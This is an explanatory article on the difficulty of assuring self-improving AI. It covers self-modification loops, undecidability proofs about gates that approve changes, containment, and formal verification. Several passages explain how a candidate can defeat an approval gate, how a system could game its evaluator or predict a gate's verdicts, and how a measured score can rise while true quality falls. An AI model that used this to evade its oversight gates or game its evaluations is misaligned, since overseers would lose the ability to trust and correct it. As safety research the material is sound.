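# Why self-improvement makes general AI systems hard to secure

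## What changes when a system can rewrite itself

Safety assurance means gathering evidence, before people depend on a system, that it will behave acceptably. Engineers do this for aircraft, medical devices and railway signals, and for the software inside them. It is harder to do for AI systems that are general or can modify themselves. A general AI system is meant to work across many kinds of tasks and settings, with no fixed list of the situations it will meet. A self-modifying system can change its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tools, tests, training process or goals. When such changes repeat, and each version of the system helps produce a more capable successor, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement.

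### The ordinary cycle of assurance

Engineers who build the software that controls a train's brakes begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, it must apply the full brake within a set number of milliseconds after the train passes a red signal. The engineers verify the program against the specification by inspection and automated analysis. For the most critical parts, they may use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. They test the program on chosen inputs, first in simulation and then on a track. They also contain it by setting technical limits on what the running system can reach or affect, so the brake controller has no connection to the passengers' wireless network. Under change control, nobody may alter the program without a recorded request, a review and new checks on whatever the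 alteration could have affected. The procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change is called a gate.

Engineers usually take for granted that the system in service is the one they checked. This matters because a proof applies only to a particular program text, and a test record only to a particular build. Change control can keep the assumption true because changes are fairly rare and come from people outside the system, who leave the checking equipment alone. A system that rewrites itself may propose hundreds of changes, some of which may affect the checking equipment.

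A system that is both general and able to rewrite itself is hard to secure because the evidence about it goes out of date with every rewrite, and there is no complete check to run again. A system with only one of these properties is easier to secure. A chatbot with frozen weights is general, and no one can list everything its users will ask, so its specification has gaps and its tests cover only a sample of cases. But what engineers learn about it stays true because it doesn't modify itself. A program that keeps rewriting its own sorting routine does outdate its evidence, but "the output is in order" is a complete requirement that a machine can quickly check after each rewrite.

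### From an intelligence explosion to an engineering problem

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than any working example. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, treats the argument as the speculative start of a field that acquired formal methods only after 2000.

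In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox turned Good's proviso into a design requirement. They called for a new field of AI safety engineering, whose grand challenge would be to give the first design a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. Ideally, each generation would give outside examiners a proof that it and any upgrade it makes are safe. They regarded confinement as a stopgap. They acknowledged that some researchers thought the challenge had no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct, because errors multiply as a design grows more complex and a single bug would void the guarantee.

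Fox was then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In an August 2014 essay on the groundwork for such a field, the institute wrote that users of a general system have every incentive to use it in more and more environments, which makes it hard to construct valid sandbox tests and requirements. The essay drew on a 2012 study of flight-critical Air Force systems, in which Hinchman and colleagues found that full testing was already becoming impossible for autonomous machines far simpler than a general AI.

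In an essay about machines that nobody had built, MIRI argued that occasional errors in a system's speech synthesis or object recognition might be tolerable. The core decision-making algorithms would need much stronger assurance, and MIRI singled out "the module that approves self-modifications". It also distinguished research on tools for checking that a system meets its specification from research on what the specification should require, and put most of its own effort into the second.

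### What a system can change

Most self-modifying systems today are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory. The code around the model that runs this loop is called the harness or scaffolding. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods by whether they update the model or the scaffolding. *Dalek* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from letting systems edit prompts to letting them edit workflows, then harness code, and then the code of the optimizer itself. Changes later in this sequence are generally harder to control.

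A system can start by rewriting its own prompts and tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches, notices this, and adds a line to its own instructions requiring tests before submission. A person can read that line and delete it. Harness code is longer, but people can still read it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes an agent that finds its logs lack the parameters of its requests, edits the logging code to record them, and in the next round uses the fuller logs to repair the code that prepares dates. Reviewers can check such changes with ordinary code review, as long as they can keep up.

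An update to a model's weights, by contrast, can change billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line, so the evidence comes mostly from how the new version behaves. The agent may also influence the weights indirectly. In a variant that Pu and colleagues describe, it revises the rule that selects training examples, and the effect appears only in models trained later.

Tests are harder to control than weights because they define what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) bases its main distinction on this point. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, which leaves no fixed reference point. There can be good reasons to change a measure. The EvoTrainer system, for example, revises its own diagnostic metrics when they give too little information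 to guide the next change. But scores under the old and new metrics are not comparable, even if the agent hasn't tampered with its checks.

Besides its tests, a system can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. In the last variant from Pu and colleagues, the agent changes how it revises its data-selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. A reviewer who approves that edit is approving a way to generate future edits that nobody has seen yet, which is why Pu and colleagues warn that such changes may invalidate earlier verification.

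Goals come last because changes to them are the hardest for people to inspect and reverse. A successor (the next version, or a new system that the present one designs or trains) may pass every test of competence and still be the wrong system because it pursues different goals. Changes that are easier to inspect and reverse can also do serious harm, even if they add only one bad line to a prompt.

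### A working loop: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof, which they considered impossible to obtain for most changes in practice, and put test results in its place. They began with one simple coding agent. It had a frozen language model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeated this loop 80 times:

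1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of offspring lowers them, but no agent's chances fall to zero.
2. A diagnosis step examines the parent's code and the log of its work on a benchmark task, and proposes one general improvement, worded like an ordinary software issue.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own Python code, which yields a new agent.
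4. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The outer program discards it otherwise.

The gate deliberately admits any agent that works and can go on modifying itself, even if its score hasn't improved. The outer program uses the score later, when it chooses parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, and a stricter gate might have ended the lineage there.

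On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The final agents had finer editing tools, made several attempts at a task, and used a model to choose among the results. Two comparisons help explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent as the permanent editor, gains came early and then tapered off. They also tried removing the archive and always building on the latest working version, and one poor modification then made later improvement harder.

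The gains also carried over to a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. This is decent evidence that the gains were not just overfitting to one model. It is still unclear whether the method is worth the resources it uses, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Dalek* cites later work in which automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat using the same amount of computing for more effort per task.

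For assurance, the scores matter less than the fact that the test evidence went out of date. A test report on the first agent would have recorded a 20% success rate and described an editing tool and a way of working that the last agent no longer had. Every later test measured only coding. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, kept a traceable record of each modification and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

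### Making the improvement procedure editable

The diagnosis step in that loop was a prompt that people had written for coding, and the system could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction was little more than to modify any part of the codebase.

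On Polyglot the new system did about as well as its predecessor, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. It also worked outside coding. In predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer designed by people. However, the first agent scored 0 because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format.

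A transfer experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on recursive improvement. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. Starting from the same basic task agent, the original meta agent produced a median improvement of zero and the evolved ones produced 0.62. The evolved agents had written themselves a performance tracker and a persistent memory of what earlier rounds had tried, and these were useful in the new field too. When the systems could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those with the inherited head start reached 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved procedure saved time, but there is no good evidence that it raised the final score, and the team state that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating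 improvement.

The hyperagents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Together with the sandbox, these form a trusted core, the part that the system cannot change and that every guarantee depends on. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts partly for safety and partly to stop the system from gaming its evaluation. They do not regard the boundary as permanent. In preliminary experiments, they let the system edit the parent-selection rule, and they name the evaluation protocols, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as parts it might later edit.

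### Programs that edit themselves and companies that build successors

These are laboratory systems of modest size. The main form of self-improvement in late 2026 is a company using its current AI model to help build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In engineering, by its account, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. At that point, AI systems were not yet designing, building and training their successors without people driving each step. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying this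 could happen in the near future.

The two forms of self-improvement make different parts of the assurance cycle harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced five or six new versions a day, each a readable edit to a Python program around a frozen model. A company produces far fewer new models, and people still decide whether to release them. But the weights change each time, and no list of edits explains how the new model differs from the old one. If the old model writes some of the training and testing software, it also influences the checks on its successor.

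Outsiders can also see much less of how companies pursue self-improvement. Both research teams released their code and logs, so anyone can trace how a given agent came about. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, still described a look at the companies' pursuit of self-improving AI as rare.

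## Why no general procedure can approve every safe change

Suppose outside examiners could see everything a company does, including the full code of every version and every proposed change. They would still want a program to do most of the checking, because a self-modifying system can propose changes faster than people can read them. Ideally, this checker would be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad change, and complete, meaning that it never rejects a good one. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics about what programs can and cannot work out, shows that no checker can be both for programs in general. A checker that covers fewer programs or rejects some good changes is still possible.

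### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell which, given any program and any input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written a program that could, called a halting checker. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker outputs. If the checker outputs "halts", the second program loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", the second program stops, so the checker is wrong either way.

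A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can finish and answer it correctly for every input. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that not only halting but every question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. In this result, known as Rice's theorem, behaviour means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

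The proof turns a checker for behaviour into a checker for halting. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs a certain password. To find out whether some program T halts, we could write a new program that runs T silently and then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password if and only if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker exists. The same argument works for any safety requirement about outputs that some programs meet and others violate.

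### A candidate that consults the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to self-modification. It models each version of a system as a program with a deliberately simple score, which is 1 if the program finishes on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the current version p with a candidate q is a good change if q scores higher than p, and a bad change otherwise, even if the scores are equal. The gate is a program that takes p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the change.

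Suppose that some gate is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now build a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p. The gate isn't sound, because it accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p. The gate isn't complete, because it rejected a real improvement. Both cases contradict the assumption, and the argument applies to any gate.

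The candidate has to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such programs exist, and a program that prints its own source code is a simple example. The proof also requires the gate to finish every time, since otherwise q might never get a result from it.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others. One example is a score of 1 for programs that meet a safety specification and 0 for those that don't, provided both kinds exist. Moser and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

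The paper acknowledges that, for a fixed p, its result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but its proof adds a concrete candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. It presents this as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system optimises whatever its evaluator rewards at the expense of the intended goal. A real system could do this without running the gate's code, by learning to predict the gate's decisions from past verdicts or a reviewer's comments. But the theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real systems produce such candidates.

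### Searching, tossing coins and keeping the gate secret

A gate has to judge every candidate it receives. Moser and colleagues proved that no program can always do even the seemingly easier job of returning one improvement on the current version, p, from a list of proposals that may contain some. This holds even if the program, called the searcher, can read the code of the generator that produces the list. Their generator puts a candidate q first on the list and fills all the other places with copies of p, which scores 0. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picked q and 1 if it didn't. So if the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it returns nothing or a copy of p, then q is an improvement and the searcher has missed it.

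A randomised gate that always finishes and is wrong with a probability of at most one third on any proposal can't exist either, even though a candidate can't predict the gate's coin tosses. Because such a gate would always finish, it could use only finitely many sequences of coin tosses on a given proposal. An ordinary program could work through all of them, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which the first proof rules out.

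Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful in practice, because a proposer without the code can't build the fatal candidate directly. But that candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false, and each verdict the proposer sees makes the gate easier to predict. The theorem also applies to a gate that remembers earlier proposals, because for every state of its memory, some candidate defeats it. A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem, since its verdict is no longer the output of a program alone.

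### Containing a superintelligence and predicting the next change

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had already used the halting problem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They considered a checker that determines, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Their proof that no such checker exists has the same form as the password argument. A program runs an arbitrary program T and then carries out a harmful operation, so it does harm if and only if T halts.

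To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people in a finite time. The theorem depends equally on their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Such a strategy is a gate that is both sound and complete. A sealed computer with no network connection doesn't meet that definition because it also blocks harmless actions, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

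Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, but Fox (2024) disputes this use of it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox argues that a contained machine must not leak secrets while it computes, even if its outputs are harmless. One machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give exactly the same outputs as a machine that never touched the secret. Containment in this sense depends on how a machine computes, so Rice's theorem alone can't show that it is undecidable. Fox is right about this limit, but the result about harm still stands because the proof that uses T and a harmful operation relies directly on the halting problem. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable.

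These results concern a program as it is now. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a program's safety survives its next change. Self-modification in this model is a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
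- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, will stay the same after the change. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, so keeping the same status is a property of behaviour. The program that never outputs anything has this property, and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it, so the theorem applies.

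The assumption about agents that behave alike may not hold for real systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis step examines the parent's code, so two agents with identical outputs but different code could have quite different successors.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule produces a successor that finishes on at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so for a program known to be safe, the right answer is always "no". In this example, no algorithm can determine whether the program was safe to begin with.

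The conclusion is true for other rules, but it needs a different argument. For example, a safe program might store an arbitrary program T without running it, under a rule that makes its successor run T and then do harm. The successor does harm if and only if T halts.

### What the theorems leave open

All these proofs concern a single procedure that must be right about every program, but engineers usually need to know about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

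CSER also argues that engineers could build an advanced AI system that can't run arbitrary programs. That may be possible in principle, but the restriction would suit today's coding agents poorly, because much of their value comes from writing programs and running them through a shell. CSER adds that a system predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice.

Developers can also avoid judging arbitrary programs by running only those that come with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful hardware should run only code that carries a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Checking a proof is mechanical and takes little computation, even if finding it took enormous effort. The AI system that found the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Programmers already do something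 similar on a smaller scale. The forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source* mentions Idris and Coq, languages whose type systems guarantee certain properties of every program they accept. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because a proof check can reject some programs that are safe. People still have to write the specification, and proofs about large systems take a lot of work.

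The theorems force a trade-off between soundness (never accepting a bad change) and completeness (never rejecting a good one). A gate can trivially achieve soundness alone by rejecting every change, or completeness alone by accepting every change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gate doesn't use scores and comes close to accepting every change.

Where a bad change could do serious harm, soundness matters more, and the practical question is how many good changes a sound gate has to reject. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, will always reject infinitely many good changes. In their model, proving that a change is an improvement requires proving that the current version scores 0. Some programs score 0 because they run forever, and no sound proof system can prove that every such program runs forever.

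A gate can fail to approve infinitely many safe changes and still approve many others. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tested a sound gate on changes to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The method takes a version that is safe by some margin and divides that margin by a limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights change. The result is a distance from that version within which every other version must also be safe. With 147,456 adjustable weights, the gate accepted no unsafe changes and about 35% of the safe ones. The safety guarantee at this size depends on an estimate of how fast behaviour can change, and Scrivens has a guarantee without such estimates only for up to 17,408 adjustable weights. A gate like this can approve adjustments close to a version known to be safe, but it can't assess a redesign.

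Scrivens compares a proof-based gate with one that works like a trained classifier, sorting changes into safe and unsafe by their features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, the classifier can reduce its risk only by rejecting more good changes. In Scrivens' example, with a million proposals and a total risk budget of one bad acceptance, a classifier could accept at most about 87 good changes. A proof-based gate could accept about 500,000, assuming it accepts half of the proposals. The figure of 87 depends on an assumed degree of overlap. Scrivens measured more overlap than that in three systems, which would make a classifier do even worse.

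### Systems that always halt

Another response is to restrict the systems themselves. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned if a given judge function approves every output the system produces. The paper accepts that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary system is aligned, and therefore argues that developers should build only systems guaranteed to halt.

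An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and then stops. If the input has L bits, a program could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check each output. This makes the question decidable, but nobody could carry out the check. With 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

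Melo and colleagues therefore suggest two less demanding methods. Developers could start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. They could also run the judge function on every output while the system is in use, and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This filter works for any model that halts, but Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge function as the main practical difficulty.

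Agents create a further problem because a language model may halt on every call while the agent keeps calling it forever. A judge that approves single outputs also gives no guarantee about the whole run. To restore a guarantee for the whole run, Melo and colleagues would add something like a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

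Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction helps with only one fixed system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration, because self-modification might produce any of them next. Even a single finite system can take too much computation to check.

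This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to check, once and in advance, everything a system might become. But it depends on future versions having no size limit. If the hardware has a fixed amount of memory, there are only finitely many configurations, and the question is decidable again, though answering it would take an impractical amount of computation. The reply is also a weak objection to building from proven components, because a developer who works that way never has to survey every configuration. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system could stop after each change and wait for a new check, though this would slow it down. Limiting self-modification to a small set of permitted changes can also avoid the theorem, but the system then loses some capacity for improvement.

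### What a step limit restores

Moser and colleagues show which guarantees limits can restore in their model. They cap the number of proposals, the number of steps for generating each one, and the number of steps, T, for running each program. A program's measured score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher scores the current version, then generates and scores proposals one at a time, skipping any that take too long to generate, and returns the first that scores higher than the current version. This procedure always finishes and never returns a program that fails to raise the measured score. If every proposal is generated in time and at least one would raise the measured score, the procedure returns an improvement.

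The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher may spend up to T steps on each program it tests, so a full run takes more than T steps, and the candidate scores 0 because it can't finish in time. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

Practical self-improvement loops such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already work within limits of this kind. But the restored guarantee covers only the measured score, and Moser and colleagues prove that the true score can fall while the measured score rises. Their example uses a set of tasks and a chain of versions. Each new version answers one more task quickly and correctly, but gets one more task wrong. It answers the remaining tasks correctly, but only after the time limit. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

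| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all these changes. With 2k tasks, k changes raise the measured score from 0 to k while lowering the true score from 2k to k. No candidate calls the gate, and the chain involves no attempt at deception. The loss does not appear in the measured score because it affects only answers that arrive after the time limit.

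A longer time limit would reveal the slow correct answers and therefore the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a short limit for each round and periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the changes adapts to the schedule of the longer evaluations.

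## Formal proof on systems of realistic size

The step limits in Moser and colleagues' model make an undecidable question decidable, but answering it may still take too long to be practical. In practice, the work a proof requires depends on how large the system is and how precisely people can state what it should do.

### State explosion

Bounded verification checks everything a system can do within a fixed limit on steps, inputs or size. The number of cases grows rapidly as the limit rises, a problem engineers call state explosion.

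A system with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. Ten bits give 1,024 states, which a computer can check instantly. With 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 585 years. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and the number of its states has 2,467 digits. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially. An agent that chooses among b actions at each of k steps can follow b^k different paths, so with ten actions there are a million paths after 6 steps and 10^20 after 20. A coding agent that can type any shell command has far more than ten actions.

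Verification tools therefore use a single formula to describe a huge set of states, or merge states whose differences don't matter, instead of checking states one at a time. This lets a bounded check cover more steps, but a check that finds no violation within 50 steps doesn't rule out one at step 51.

A proof can cover any number of steps if it uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and each step adds 2. The invariant "the counter is even" proves that the counter never reaches 7, whereas checking the first thousand steps rules out 7 only for those steps. The proof takes two lines however long the program runs. The hard part is finding the invariants, because a real program needs many of them and they depend on one another.

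### What it took to prove a kernel correct

The classic success is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that their kernel's C code always follows its specification.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one covers what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any task that is ready to run. The second is more detailed, and its scheduler picks a task by searching a set of priority queues. The third is the C code. The team proved that the second and third descriptions each allow only behavior that the one before allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop,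 whatever the programs running on it do.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 for the seL4 proof itself and 9 for tools and libraries. Much of the work was finding and proving more than 150 invariants. Ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before verification of that code began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

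The team also designed the kernel to be easy to prove correct. It ran on a single processor, kept interrupts mostly switched off and left device drivers outside the kernel. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the kernel's binary code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. As the 2009 paper acknowledges, no proof of this kind can show that the specification describes what users want.

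For a system that modifies itself, the effort of repairing a proof after each change matters more than the effort of the first proof. Small local optimisations to the seL4 kernel took little effort to re-verify. One new system call took a day to design and build and less than a person-week to prove. But a new kind of access token, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Adding interrupts and memory management took 1.5 to 2 person-years of re-verification. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced five or six versions a day, and no human team could have repaired proofs at that rate.

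### Why neural networks are harder

Klein and colleagues could divide their proof by kernel function, stating what must be true before and after each one runs. A trained neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from many weights, none with a stated purpose, so a proof has to cover the arithmetic of the whole network.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advises whether to turn. Each has 300 ReLU nodes, which add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a tool fixes which of these two cases applies to each node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes allow up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about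 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the required property, and at first lets some nodes break the ReLU rule. It then corrects these nodes one by one, and considers a node's two cases separately only if the corrections don't give an answer. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

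They also showed that exact checking is NP-complete, even for simple properties. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. NP-completeness alone doesn't show that checking must take exponential time. Researchers used to draw such conclusions by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026.

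Newer tools mostly take a whole region of inputs and calculate bounds, layer by layer, within which each node's value must lie. If the bounds on the output rule out a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the networks on which developers now compare such tools. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the smallest has about 100. A tool can run out of time on any of these networks, so their sizes don't show what it can verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. The competition's network for classifying sentences had about 4,000 parameters.

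The properties proved are also narrow. Many are versions of robustness, which requires that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels, don't change the network's answer. Others concern the stability of a controller or the safety of an aircraft's manoeuvres. Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to write down, but it doesn't require the answer to be right. For a chatbot or a coding agent, people care about something like "harmlessness", which has no agreed formula.

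The verifiers need checking too. In the competition, a tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They accept a report that the property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Many tools also calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, although in practice networks round them. The tool in second place, vibecheck, came from two months of work with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If a self-improving system could write its own verifier in this way, someone else would need to establish that the verifier was sound.

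### Guarantees about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to require proofs for physical machines as well as for software. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would operate only with a proof that its product was safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a related proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Supporters argue that testing is too weak when an attacker, or the AI system itself, may be looking for the cases that the testers missed.

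The obvious weak point is the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker objects that the proposal hasn't solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and the speaker would rather spend that time studying specific threats directly.

To prove that a new viral sequence from the DNA synthesiser is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the virus does in a human body, and detailed data about that body. Critics of the proposal point out that a leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions.

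A supporter in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification, within the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Other supporters suggest monitoring the system's surroundings while it runs and switching it to a safe mode when the model's predictions fail.

This answer is reasonable for the aircraft networks, where the relevant variables are distances, speeds and courses, but much weaker for "harmless to humans". A more modest specification can sometimes avoid the biology. For example, a synthesiser could make only the sequences on an approved list, and engineers could prove that its software enforces the list. The machine would then reject many harmless sequences, and its safety would depend on the people who compiled the list. The critics seem right that strong guarantees about broad harms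 are not close, but their argument doesn't rule out proofs about the software that limits what an AI system can do.

### When AI agents write the proofs

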